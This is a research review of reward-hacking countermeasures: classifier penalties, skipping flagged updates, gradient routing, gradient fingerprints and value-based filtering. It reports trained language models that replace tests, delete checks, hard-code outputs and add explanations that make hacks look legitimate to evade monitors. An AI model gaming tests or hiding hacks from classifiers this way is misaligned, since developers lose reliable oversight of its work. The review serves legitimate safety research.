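Skipping brought no benefit with judges in the 2026 comparison. A judge reads only the text of an answer, so changes in the policy's activations can't affect the score unless they change what the policy writes. The main advantage of skipping with probes is that it prevents representation drift, which doesn't help with judges.

Wong and colleagues studied how policies evaded judges in their penalty runs. Hacks became more likely to include explanations or other material that made them look legitimate. For example, 29% of hacks had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a classifier. No single trait accounted for much of the evasion, since every correlation between a trait and the judge's accuracy was weaker than 0.2. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had studied a judge that reads a model's reasoning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior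 and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), but they tested penalties rather than skipping.

A second judge may not help much. In three runs, the accuracy of the Qwen judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34% on the same answers. The policy had apparently found weaknesses that the judges shared.

The choice of judge still matters. Before training, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 performed almost identically, each catching 67% of hacks at a false-positive rate of about 4%. But GLM's accuracy fell less during training. Models trained with a GLM penalty solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with a Qwen penalty. Letting the judges reason before giving a score improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM's. Skipping updates would rely on the same flags, so a judge's accuracy before training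 is also a poor guide to how well it would work for skipping.

### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then tried to improve on their standard penalties in two other environments. They lowered the classifiers' thresholds and replaced some of the hardest training examples with easier ones. They also switched from a penalty to skipping updates for the probes, and used a more capable model for the judges while keeping the penalty.

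In the medical environment described earlier, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis earns half as much as a correct answer. The standard probe penalty didn't reduce this kind of agreement. At its original threshold, the probe caught 18% of violations and wrongly flagged 10% of other answers. Lowering the threshold raised these rates to 75% and 48%.

All three changes together reduced the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with using no classifier, to about the level of models trained without the incentive to agree. Medical accuracy was only 1.2 points lower. Removing any one of the changes weakened the result, so skipping appears to have contributed to it. The improved judge penalty reduced the hacking rate by a similar amount, 23.2 points, with no loss of accuracy.

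This is a favourable environment for skipping, because training discourages even missed violations once the kept answers average more than 0.5. The untrained model answered about 25% of the original questions correctly and 56% of the easier ones. On the easier set, correct answers alone therefore bring the average above 0.5 from the start, although the average will vary between questions.

In the biography environment, a policy writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns points for accuracy, detail and quality. Doubling the reward for detail leads it to fill the paragraph with invented facts. Without a classifier, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the accuracy score fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

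Skipping with the improved probe setup reduced hacking by only 9 points. Replacing skipping with a penalty reduced hacking slightly more, and using the original, harder dataset also helped slightly. The differences were small, but they show that the benefit of skipping in the medical environment doesn't carry over reliably to other tasks.

The biography probe was probably too weak for either method. It detected 68% of hacks in the test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Its false-positive rate in the test data was 32%. If that rate held during training, the probe flagged invented biographies about as often as honest ones, and dropping the flagged samples would barely have changed the share of hacks in the update.

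The improved judge, by contrast, suppressed hacking completely, a reduction of 86.2 points, but it used a penalty rather than skipping updates. An earlier abstract by Wong and colleagues reported that better designs cut hacking in the two environments from 70–100% to 0%. The later version claims only that some interventions reduced it to its level before training. The strongest biography result in each version is not evidence for skipping.

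### Why the two studies give different advice

The 2025 study favours penalties because they led to less hacking, while the 2026 study favours skipping with probes because it prevented representation drift. The studies also differ in several other ways.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per method | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps on the coding task | 200 | 400 |
| Examples used to train the main probe | This hack and two related ones | General deception |
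| Probe's AUC on coding answers | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Main reason for the advice | Hacking rate | Representation drift |

The number of runs limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the 2025 results, but neither it nor the length of training explains why the probe penalty went from complete success in 2025 to frequent failure in 2026. In 2026, policies evaded the penalty within the first 200 steps, so the failures would have been visible in runs as short as those in 2025.

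The type of probe is a better explanation, because a penalty based on a probe trained on the exact hack suppressed hacking in both studies, while one based on a probe for general deception usually failed. The 2025 advice therefore assumes that developers already have examples of the hack they want to prevent. Even with such examples, the drift that appeared with new seeds in 2026 suggests that a successful penalty can damage the probe.

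A developer who relies on the probe to monitor the finished model has good reason to prevent drift. But an intact probe is of limited use if the policy has learned exactly the hacks that the probe misses, as happened under skipping. The 2026 comparison gives no reason to prefer skipping for reducing hacking on the coding task.

Wong and colleagues also advise developers to choose thresholds that catch most hacks, even if they produce many false positives. This is in some tension with their advice to skip updates on flagged samples. On the coding task, the loosest probe threshold flags about 40% of innocent answers before training begins, which leaves less room before over-screening sets in. The medical policy tolerated a false-positive rate of 48%, but there a missed violation earned only half as much reward as a correct answer, whereas in coding it earns the same.

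## Experiments with a classifier that has a systematic blind spot

Ward and colleagues used simple rules as classifiers in their reinforcement-learning experiments. Each rule catches some forms of a hack every time and never catches the others, so the researchers know exactly what its blind spot is and can check whether the policy learns the forms it misses. They didn't use trained probes or judges because these make so many kinds of error that when a policy evades one, it is hard to tell which error it exploited.

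### A penalty in Countdown-Code

The larger of these experiments trains Qwen3-8B in the environment that Khalifa and colleagues built for *Countdown-Code*. The model must combine a few given numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target, such as 44 + 19 + 35 for 98. The prompt contains two files, one with a blank for the expression and one with the test that checks it. The model returns both files and earns full reward if its solution passes the test it returned.

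The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears exactly once, or changing the problem to an easier one. The classifier flags every replaced test and nothing else.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on data from the original study so that it would start hacking more consistently. It then hacked in 4.7% of answers, replacing the test in 2.0%, deleting the number check in 1.6% and changing the problem in 0.8%. The classifier's recall at that point was therefore about 43%.

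Without intervention, the policy learned to replace the test in most of its answers. With a penalty, it never replaced the test but deleted the number check in about 26% of answers, 16 times the starting rate. Other penalty sizes gave similar results, as the earlier analysis of systematic errors predicts.

By the end, the classifier's recall had fallen to zero, so a developer who trusted it would have concluded that the model wasn't hacking. In an appendix, Ward and colleagues rank models as a developer might, by proxy reward minus twice the rate of flagged hacks. Excluding gradient routing, the top-ranked model is one trained with a penalty, and it hacks in 28% of its answers.

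The substitution also appeared on a task outside the training environment. On a hackable version of LeetCode, the penalised models hacked in about 39% of answers, adding up the reported categories, compared with 11.5% before reinforcement learning. Only 0.4% of answers replaced the tests with ones that always pass, but 29% hard-coded the expected outputs. The rates varied widely between the three runs.

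Undetected hacks spread even though the model could already solve many of the problems. Before reinforcement learning, it solved about 60% of them in a version of the task where it couldn't edit the files. The final hacking rate would fit a policy that solves the problems it can and deletes the check on the ones it can't, but the researchers don't break the rate down by difficulty. Skipping updates on flagged samples would leave the same incentive to delete the check when the classifier misses it.

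### What the study shows about filtering

The researchers never tried filtering, or skipping, on Countdown-Code, so the 26% is evidence only about penalties. The abstract's claim that filtering also failed isn't based on the Countdown-Code results. The next table separates the claim about filtering from the claim about penalties.

| Experiment | Result with a penalty | Result with filtering |
|---|---|---|
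| Countdown-Code, Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | About 26% hacking, none of it flagged | Not tested |
| Six toy environments, SmolLM2-135M, reinforcement learning | High rates of undetected hacking | High rates of undetected hacking |
| Terminal tasks, Qwen3-32B, supervised fine-tuning | Not tested | More than about 5% hacking on ordinary prompts |

The evidence on filtering during reinforcement learning therefore comes entirely from the toy environments. Ward and colleagues plot the results without giving percentages. They report that the filtered models, like the penalised ones, hacked almost exclusively in undetectable ways.

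The toy environments use SmolLM2-135M, which has about one sixtieth as many parameters as Qwen3-8B. In each environment, the model can hack on half the prompts. The last column of the next table gives the classifier's recall before training, calculated from the reported starting rates.

| Environment | Task | Hack | What the classifier misses | Starting recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat_extra | Repeat a phrase once | Repeat it several times | Repeats with words in between | About 33% |
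| addition | Add two three-digit numbers | Insert "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Answers without "indeed" | 81% |
| sort | Sort a list of numbers | Copy the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other text between the numbers | 30% |
| object_qa | Answer questions about objects | Insert the same four words | Answers with only "indeed" | 20% |
| cities_qa | Say which country a city is in | Insert the same four words | Answers without "indeed" | 59% |
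| persona_qa | Answer questions about objects in a set tone | Insert flattering words | Answers without "beautiful" | 33% |

In four of the six environments, the classifier missed most hacks even before training began, so filtering would have worked poorly there even if the errors had been random. The addition environment comes closest to testing a reasonably good classifier with a blind spot.

Preventing hacking by filtering was also harder here than it would have been in Countdown-Code, where a correct solution earns as much as an undetected hack. In object_qa, a correct answer earns 1.0 and each of the four words adds 0.1, so "A banana is indeed yellow" earns 1.1 without being flagged, which is more than any honest answer can earn.

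Even the small bonus in object_qa can dominate training. Suppose the policy has learned to answer a question correctly every time, and one of its 32 answers contains "indeed". The classifier flags none of them, so filtering changes nothing. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer with "indeed" has an advantage of about +5.6 and each of the others has −0.18. The division cancels the size of the bonus, so a bonus of 1.0 would give the same advantages.

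The researchers also tuned the environments so that unprotected training led to the detectable form of the hack and penalties failed to suppress the undetectable form. The toy results show that filtering can fail completely when a classifier has a blind spot, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this happens in practice. The paper doesn't specify which baseline the filtering runs used, and the earlier derivation showed that a poor choice would itself encourage hacking.

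### Gradient routing as an alternative to skipping

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of choosing which parts of a network each training example can change. Ward and colleagues apply it to reward hacking. They freeze the original model and add two adapters, one permanent and one removable. Each adapter is a small group of extra neurons in every layer. Together, they increase Qwen3-8B's parameter count by about 0.7%.

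The policy generates its answers with both adapters switched on. Unflagged answers update both adapters, while flagged answers update only the removable one, at twice the usual strength.

For the permanent adapter, this is the same as skipping with the kept average as the baseline. The removable adapter makes a difference by changing which answers the policy writes and how much the permanent adapter learns from them.

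The doubling is meant to prevent the flags from acting as a hidden penalty. A flagged answer trains only half of the new parameters, so at normal strength the policy would learn flagged hacks more slowly than missed ones, and training would favour hacks that evade the classifier. With the doubling, training reinforces flagged and missed hacks at about the same rate. The policy therefore gains roughly nothing when the classifier misses a hack instead of flagging it, whereas it would gain under skipping or a penalty.

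The finished model has to work without the removable adapter, but none of the training described so far is done without it. The researchers therefore switch the adapter off for a small share of the training, which uses a separate environment with no opportunity to hack. They call this anchoring. In the Countdown-Code runs, the separate environment consists of ordinary LeetCode problems, with 64 answers to these for every 1,024 from the main task.

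The table compares hacking rates in Countdown-Code. The rates for routing are measured after the researchers delete the removable adapter.

| Training method | Runs | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 4.7% |
| Penalty | 3 | About 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | 3 | About 22% |
| Routing with anchoring | 8 | 1.6% |
| Routing without anchoring | 3 | 0.4% |

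In the version without routing, every answer updates both adapters, but the researchers still delete one of them at the end. This model solves as many problems as the routed model but hacks far more. Deleting an adapter therefore isn't enough to remove the hacking, and the flags make a difference.

The routed model also learned the task. The paper reports a gain of about 16 percentage points over the starting model, although an appendix table implies 19. Training only on the LeetCode problems produced no hacking but improved the Countdown score only slightly, so anchoring doesn't explain the gain.

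The comparison with the penalty is less controlled because the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They chose a rate three times as high for the penalty as for routing, which may have helped hacks to spread. The version without routing is the fairer comparison because it used the same rate as the routed model.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the hack, then removes it afterwards. In the main task, it reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. In a milder version where only half of the prompts allowed hacking, it did as well as routing on both hacking and problem-solving.

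### Why undetected hacks still earn a reward

Ward and colleagues' claim that the model doesn't learn to hide misbehaviour, since the classifier isn't part of the reward, is true only in a limited sense. Routing takes away the advantage of an undetected hack over a flagged one. But an undetected hack still gets its full reward, which is more than an honest failure gets, and it updates the permanent adapter as well as the removable one.

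In Countdown-Code, undetected hacks never became common, and flagged hacks seem to have crowded them out. While both adapters were on, the policy replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. Doing so already earned full reward, so training put little pressure on the policy to find another hack. The scarcity of undetected hacks protected the permanent adapter, but the experiment therefore did not show what routing does when the policy writes many of them.

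This protection depends on the classifier catching the hack that the policy would otherwise favour. The researchers tested this by swapping the detectable and undetectable words in some toy environments. Routing still worked in cities_qa and persona_qa, where the classifier kept catching a substantial share of hacks. In the addition environment, the routed model hacked about 60% of the time. Based on the starting rates, the swap could have cut recall there from 81% to as little as 19%.

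Routing can work even when recall starts low. In object_qa, it worked with a starting recall of 20%, and the detectable words became common during training. In a separate test, the classifier missed detectable hacks at random, catching as few as 10% of them. Routing led to less hacking than a penalty at every level of recall, though often with worse performance on the task.

In some of the toy environments, undetected hacks kept appearing throughout training, so crowding out can't be the whole explanation. The removable adapter may learn a general tendency to hack from the flagged examples. If so, it would already make undetected hacks likely, and training on them would change the permanent adapter less.

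Cloud and colleagues proposed a related effect called absorption. If part of a network already has features that are useful for a behaviour, further training on similar examples tends to strengthen those features instead of creating new ones elsewhere. In one experiment, they routed updates for the word "California" to one dimension of a small language model's activations. That dimension also came to represent words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose updates they had not routed.

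They also tested whether routing could make a model bad at children's stories that mention forests or trees. When they labelled only some of those stories, routing removed the ability more effectively than filtering out the labelled ones, but made the model somewhat worse at other stories. The labels were missing at random, so this is better evidence that routing works with incomplete labels than that it works when the classifier has a systematic blind spot.

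For reward hacking, there is little evidence of absorption. Ward and colleagues found no strong separation between the sizes of the gradients reaching each adapter. Results on the hackable LeetCode task were more encouraging. With the removable adapter on, the routed model hacked in about 40% of answers, mostly by hard-coding outputs, which it had no chance to practise on Countdown-Code. Deleting the adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%, slightly below the rate before reinforcement learning. The adapter had therefore learned something broader than the flagged hack. But this generalisation was fragile. In four of five tested prompt formats that differed more from the training format, the adapter hardly affected hacking.

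Routing can also fail by reinforcing the flagged hack too much. In a harder version of the sorting environment, the policy copied the list on every prompt, so it never produced sorted lists that training could reinforce. A penalty did slightly better because it pushed the policy toward other outputs. Skipping would at least avoid reinforcing the copies that the classifier catches.

### The penalty in the toy environments

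The toy experiments combined routing with a penalty, so their results don't isolate the effect of routing. The researchers had difficulty designing separate hack-free environments for such a small model, so they did the anchoring in the original environment and penalised flagged answers there. Each batch contained 512 routed answers and 128 answers from the permanent adapter alone. One answer in five was therefore subject to a penalty, which creates some pressure to evade the classifier.

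The penalty seems to have mattered more for performance than for hacking. Without anchoring, the average hacking rates stayed about the same, but task performance dropped to almost zero in two environments and below the untrained model's in a third. A model that no longer produces sensible answers may avoid hacking for that reason alone, so the low hacking rates without anchoring are hard to interpret.

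In another version, the researchers replaced the penalised answers with safe prompts, on which hacking was impossible. The trained models didn't hack, even with 16 routed answers for every anchoring answer. Penalties failed to eliminate hacking in five of the six environments, even when half the training used safe prompts. This is better evidence that routing can work without a penalty, but the researchers concede that the safe prompts may have caused the improvement on the tasks.

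Cloud and colleagues had also compared routing with filtering in reinforcement learning, in a much simpler setting. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid, where it was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. A supervisor could tell the two apart in only some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under supervision. When the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching either object unsupervised, it learned to avoid supervised ghosts and seek out nearby unsupervised ones.

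Their filtering method discarded every episode whose outcome the supervisor couldn't see, and it never learned the task, however long it trained. A comparison method could see every outcome but discarded episodes at random to match the amount of supervision, and it eventually learned the task. Filtering therefore failed because of which episodes it removed, not how many. Their filtering rule is stricter than skipping, which keeps anything the classifier doesn't flag, but the result is a warning that filtering can bias the remaining data.

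### Routing compared with perfectly filtered data

Ward and colleagues also compared routing with perfect filtering, but only in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models carrying out coding tasks in a terminal. Half of the records contained reward hacking. The researchers labelled a random 20% of the hacks and treated everything else as unlabelled.

Filtering out the labelled hacks changes this dataset very little. Of every 100 records, 50 are hacks, and 10 of those are labelled. The perfect filter removes all 50 hacks, while removing just the labelled ones leaves 40 hacks among 90 records, which lowers the share of hacks from 50% to 44%.

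The finished models then attempted 99 new tasks with flaws in their grading. On ordinary prompts, all of them hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, except those trained without intervention or with filtering based on the incomplete labels. These results give little reason to prefer routing, since hacking was also below that level with perfect filtering and with two adapters but no routing, and the model with two adapters but no routing solved more tasks than the routed model.

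The difference appeared when a prompt explicitly told the models to find a way around the grading. The routed model never hacked, while the model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked on roughly 30% of tasks, about as often as the untrained model. Without routing, the rate was roughly 80%. The routed model and the one trained on filtered data solved about the same number of tasks honestly.

Perfect filtering therefore kept the training data from teaching the model to hack, but it didn't reduce the model's existing tendency to hack, whereas routing did. One possible reason is that the permanent adapter learned to counteract the removable one on honest examples, and this resistance remained after the researchers deleted the removable adapter. The researchers don't test this explanation. They point out that ignoring an instruction to hack may be undesirable, since the model isn't doing what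 the user asked.

The experiment used one training run per method, and the missing labels were random. It shows that routing can outperform perfect filtering in an unusual test, but it provides little evidence about systematic blind spots.

### Gradient fingerprints

Another approach is to shrink the blind spot. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proposes a classifier called GRIFT to detect hacks that leave little trace in the text. In the paper's mathematics task, for example, the prompt contains the correct answer disguised as a problem number, so a model can copy the answer and still write plausible-looking reasoning.

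GRIFT calculates how the model's parameters would change to make a given response more likely, which is the same kind of gradient that appears in the policy-gradient formula. To keep the calculation manageable, it uses small adapters in the five layers where the model's activations change most from one layer to the next. It then compresses the result into a vector of 1,024 numbers, called the fingerprint, and scales all fingerprints to the same length.

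A standard clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups. A language model that stands in for a human expert reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group, and the group with more honest responses becomes the honest one. Each response then gets a score for how likely it is to be a hack:

$$S = \frac{e^{-d_h}}{e^{-d_h}+e^{-d_c}}$$

Here d_h and d_c are the squared distances from the response's fingerprint to the centres of the hacking and honest groups. A response with d_h = 0.4 and d_c = 0.8 would score 0.60.

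Wang and colleagues checked which responses were really hacks by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one. They counted a response as a hack if the model was right only with the correct hint. On a coding task with a similar hint, GRIFT reached an F1 score of around 80%, where F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. A language-model judge that read the reasoning reached about 10%. TRACE, which measures how early the model can give the right answer by cutting its reasoning short, reached about 60%.

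The method has its own blind spots. Its F1 score fell once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. The labelling can also miss hacks. On the coding task, the language model labelled 94–100% of the responses it read from the honest group as free of hacking, but the test with wrong hints confirmed only 55–59%.

To test whether GRIFT could suppress hacking, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and stopped before hacking became dominant. They sampled new responses from this checkpoint, kept those with correct final answers, used GRIFT to remove suspected hacks, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The next table shows the share of test problems that the models solved without relying on the hint.

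| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Early checkpoint | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection of correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned on answers selected by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuned on answers selected by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

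GRIFT did best among the filters but fell well short of training without the loophole. Starting from the early checkpoint, it closed about 37% of the gap in mathematics and 22% in code. In mathematics, 12% of the responses it selected still failed the test with wrong hints.

Another experiment tested the method on multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can be rewarded for a lucky guess. Accuracy rose from 45.6% at the early checkpoint to 53.5%, compared with 48.3% for a random selection of correct answers. Guessing is always possible in this format, so there is no version without the loophole for comparison.

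These results support using gradients to clean a fixed set of answers, but they don't show that GRIFT would remain accurate if a trainer used it to skip updates throughout reinforcement learning. The model was fine-tuned on a single filtered dataset, so it could not find the hacks GRIFT misses through trial and error.

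## Experiments that set a threshold on a learned estimate of value

The classifiers described so far flag samples that look like hacks. A trainer can instead estimate how well the policy would perform after learning from a sample, and skip the sample if that estimate falls. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, using small agents that play grid games or control simulated robots.

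These agents learn from transitions, each of which records a situation, the agent's action, the reward and the next situation. The agent stores transitions in a replay buffer and trains a value function on random batches of them to predict the total future reward of each action. Skipping a transition means leaving it out of the buffer, so it never contributes to an update. This method doesn't compare answers with a group average, so it avoids the choice of baseline that complicates skipping in GRPO.

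### Forecasting the effect of one transition

Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) adds a reward model, which learns to predict the reward for each action. When a new transition arrives, MCVL copies the agent twice and trains both copies for the same number of steps. One copy trains on the existing buffer, and the other trains on the buffer plus the new transition. MCVL then runs the two resulting policies in a simulator from the same starting situations and scores each run:

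$$\text{score} = \hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\,\hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n\,\hat q_n$$

Each r̂ is the reward model's prediction for one simulated step, q̂ is the value function's estimate of the total reward from step n onwards, and γ discounts later rewards. The reward model and value function stay frozen during the comparison. MCVL admits the transition only if the policy trained with it scores at least as high on average as the policy trained without it. To save time, it runs this check only when the observed reward differs from the reward model's prediction by more than a set amount.

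In the game Box Moving, the agent should move a box upwards by stepping on arrows. A faulty cell gives a reward of +5, but an agent that keeps collecting this bonus moves the box down. The reward model has trained only on a version of the game without the bonus, so it gives a low score to a policy that moves the box down, and MCVL rejects the transition that collects the bonus. In another version, the bonus doesn't interfere with moving the box up. There MCVL accepts every transition, so it doesn't reject a reward just because it failed to predict it.

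### What the guarantee covers

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimated return of each forecast policy is within ε of its true return, MCVL rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. The estimator can overestimate the worse policy's return by at most ε and underestimate the better one's by at most ε, so these errors can't reverse the policies' order when their true returns differ by more than 2ε. By the same reasoning, MCVL never rejects a transition that would raise the true return by more than 2ε.

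For example, suppose ε is 3 and the policy trained without the transition has a true return of 50, so it scores at least 47. If the policy trained with the transition has a true return of 43, it scores at most 46, and MCVL rejects the transition. But if its true return is 45, it could score 48 while the other policy scores 47. MCVL would then admit a transition that lowers the true return by 5.

Such losses could add up because the estimator keeps training. If a fixed estimator gave a score of 48 to a policy worth 45, it could prefer a policy worth 40 only by overestimating it by at least 8. A retrained estimator could score the first policy at 42 and the second at 43, both within 3 of their true values, and so allow another loss of 5. Ten such decisions would reduce the return from 50 to zero, even though each one satisfies the bound. This is a worst case, and the researchers expect the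 errors to partly cancel because the same estimator scores both policies from the same starting situations.

The value of ε depends on the errors of the two learned models. With an exact simulator and enough runs,

$$\epsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q$$

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function. At the default settings, a discount of 0.95 and 30 simulated steps, this is about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. Errors of 0.1 and 2 would therefore allow a loss of about 4 per decision. However, these are errors relative to the true reward. If the reward model learned to expect a worthless +5 bonus, ε_R would be at least 5 and the allowed loss would exceed 150. The guarantee is useful only while the estimator hasn't learned to value the hack.

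### Results on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues used four grid games and three robot tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

| Task | Intended behaviour | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell that pays +5 |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | Crossing the cell goes unpunished when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
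| Rocks and Diamonds | Push diamonds to a goal area | A switch makes rocks pay 10 times as much as diamonds |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Holding the arm in one small region pays +50 |
| Ant | Walk forwards | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays a bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | Running with the front close to the ground pays a bonus |

The experiments used 10 seeds for each method. The ordinary agents learned to hack, while the MCVL agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven tasks. In the robot tasks, a policy that stopped learning after its initial training did much worse than MCVL, so MCVL didn't succeed merely by blocking all further learning. Skipping worked better here than in any of the language-model experiments.

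The agents had considerable help, though, because MCVL used the real environment as its simulator in nearly all the experiments. The researchers tested a learned simulator only in Box Moving, where it worked equally well. In Tomato Watering, MCVL prevented hacking only when they supplied a simulator whose predictions the bucket didn't distort.

MCVL also needs starting data without hacks. For the grid games, this data came from versions without the loophole, and for the robots it came from random movements, which seldom trigger the bonuses. Without initial training on this data, MCVL did no better than the ordinary agent in Box Moving, but 300 training steps were enough for all 10 seeds. Clean data for the LeetCode task would be easy to collect because the untrained model hardly ever tried to hack, but it would be much harder to find for a loophole that nobody had noticed.

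The researchers also considered penalizing agents for moving away from a known safe policy. They didn't train agents with this penalty, but used policies they had already trained to calculate whether any penalty size would rank the policy trained on the true reward above both the safe policy and the hacking one. In Rocks and Diamonds, no size did so for any seed, because a penalty large enough to rule out hacking also ruled out legitimate improvement.

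### How much the check contributes

A simpler method did almost as well on most of the tasks. The researchers froze the reward model after the initial training, so it was never trained on the hack, and trained the agent on its predictions instead of the observed rewards. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, without rejecting any transitions or using the forecasts.

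The check made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor, where nine of 10 seeds trained without it did worse than the worst seed trained on the true reward. In Ant, one seed learned to exploit errors in the frozen reward model, and its predicted reward rose far above any achievable level while its true performance collapsed. Even with the check, two Ant seeds and one HalfCheetah seed finished below the worst seed trained on the true reward, compared with three of each without it.

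In Box Moving, discarding rejected transitions worked better than keeping them with a large negative reward. Penalised transitions accumulate in the buffer, so the forecast copies also learn to avoid the hack. The policies trained with and without a new hacking transition then behave alike, and MCVL can't detect that the transition is harmful. This reason to prefer skipping is specific to MCVL, which has to let a copy of the agent learn the hack in order to reject it.

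Two other shortcuts failed. Discarding every transition with a surprising reward also removed useful experience, and the agent never reached the best policy. Comparing policies after a single update didn't reliably prevent hacking, because one update barely changes behaviour. By the time the policy changed visibly, the value function and the reward model had already learned to favour the hack.

MCVL also resets the environment after each rejection, ending the episode. In early experiments without resets, it sometimes missed a second hack in the same episode because the buffer no longer contained the steps leading up to that hack. The main results therefore come from skipping combined with resets, which also keep the agent away from any situation that follows a hack. A coding agent would do the equivalent by abandoning a task at its first flagged action.

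### Failures and cost

The estimator became less reliable when conditions differed from its starting data. In Absent Supervisor, increasing the number of supervisors from one to 10 changed only what the agent saw, but MCVL detected hacks less consistently. Removing two walls, which opened a new route to the goal, had a similar effect. Very short simulations could also wrongly give a higher score to a hacking policy that stayed in place, because a non-hacking policy sometimes has to pass through several unrewarding situations first.

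MCVL also can't reject a hack that the estimator already scores highly. The paper's example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. If the reward model has learned to score boosts highly, a policy that collects more of them gets a higher score.

Training took 1.8 times as long as usual for Reacher, 3.0 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah. At the default settings for the grid games, each check requires 10,000 updates and 1,200 simulated steps. Wong and colleagues' language-model runs had only 400 updates in total, so forecasting every suspicious answer this way would take far more computation than the training.

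### The over-optimisation curve

Research on language models has mostly set thresholds on the score from a reward model, which learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers. The main danger in this setting is over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and then fell.

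They fitted this curve as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. It measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original ones. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and for reinforcement learning, the gold scores are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

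The coefficient α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it turns into a loss. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best-of-n score would peak at 1.0 when d is 2 and return to zero when d is 4. Reaching the peak would take about 150 answers per prompt.

Larger proxies and more preference data led to better gold scores. A KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping, since it limited how far the policy moved along the curve but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. It varies the number of preference comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and reports that a curve based on √(log M) fits well. Over that range, √(log M) grows by only about 40%, which suggests that reward models improve slowly as preference data is added.

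### Stopping each reward where it stops being useful

The peak of Gao and colleagues' curve is a natural place for a threshold. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call the proxy reward at that peak the proxy point. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two automatic rewards. One measured how closely a reply matched a reference reply's wording, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text-quality measures stood in for human judgement.

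Their method gives each reward a weight that changes during training, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$L = v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

Here v₀ is the main objective, v_i is the average value of reward i, and θ_i is that reward's proxy point. The multiplier μ_i rises when reward i is below its target, which gives that reward more weight in training. In a version that holds each reward at its target, the multiplier can become negative after the reward overshoots, which pushes the reward back down.

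The two most successful versions both trained the model mainly to stay close to the original. One also required the rewards to reach their proxy points, and the other held them there. A third version, the closest to a hard limit, maximised the rewards but capped them at their proxy points. It performed worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The experiment therefore supports training towards a target more than imposing a ceiling.

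The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made performance level off early, and setting them 10% too high allowed over-optimisation. The proxy points also depended on each other. The best pair differed from the pair found by training on each reward separately, and worked better than that pair.

Finding the proxy points took 10 training runs. The researchers also developed a search that adjusts the thresholds within one run, but it still requires measuring true performance occasionally. A developer who can measure true performance could also stop training when it starts to fall.

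### Later tests of reward limits

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of limit on Alpaca-7B, a much larger model than GPT-2, using three sizes of proxy reward model and a gold model based on Llama3-8B. The constraint held the proxy reward close to its threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. The quality of a policy's outputs can therefore change while its proxy score stays the same, so limiting the score alone doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

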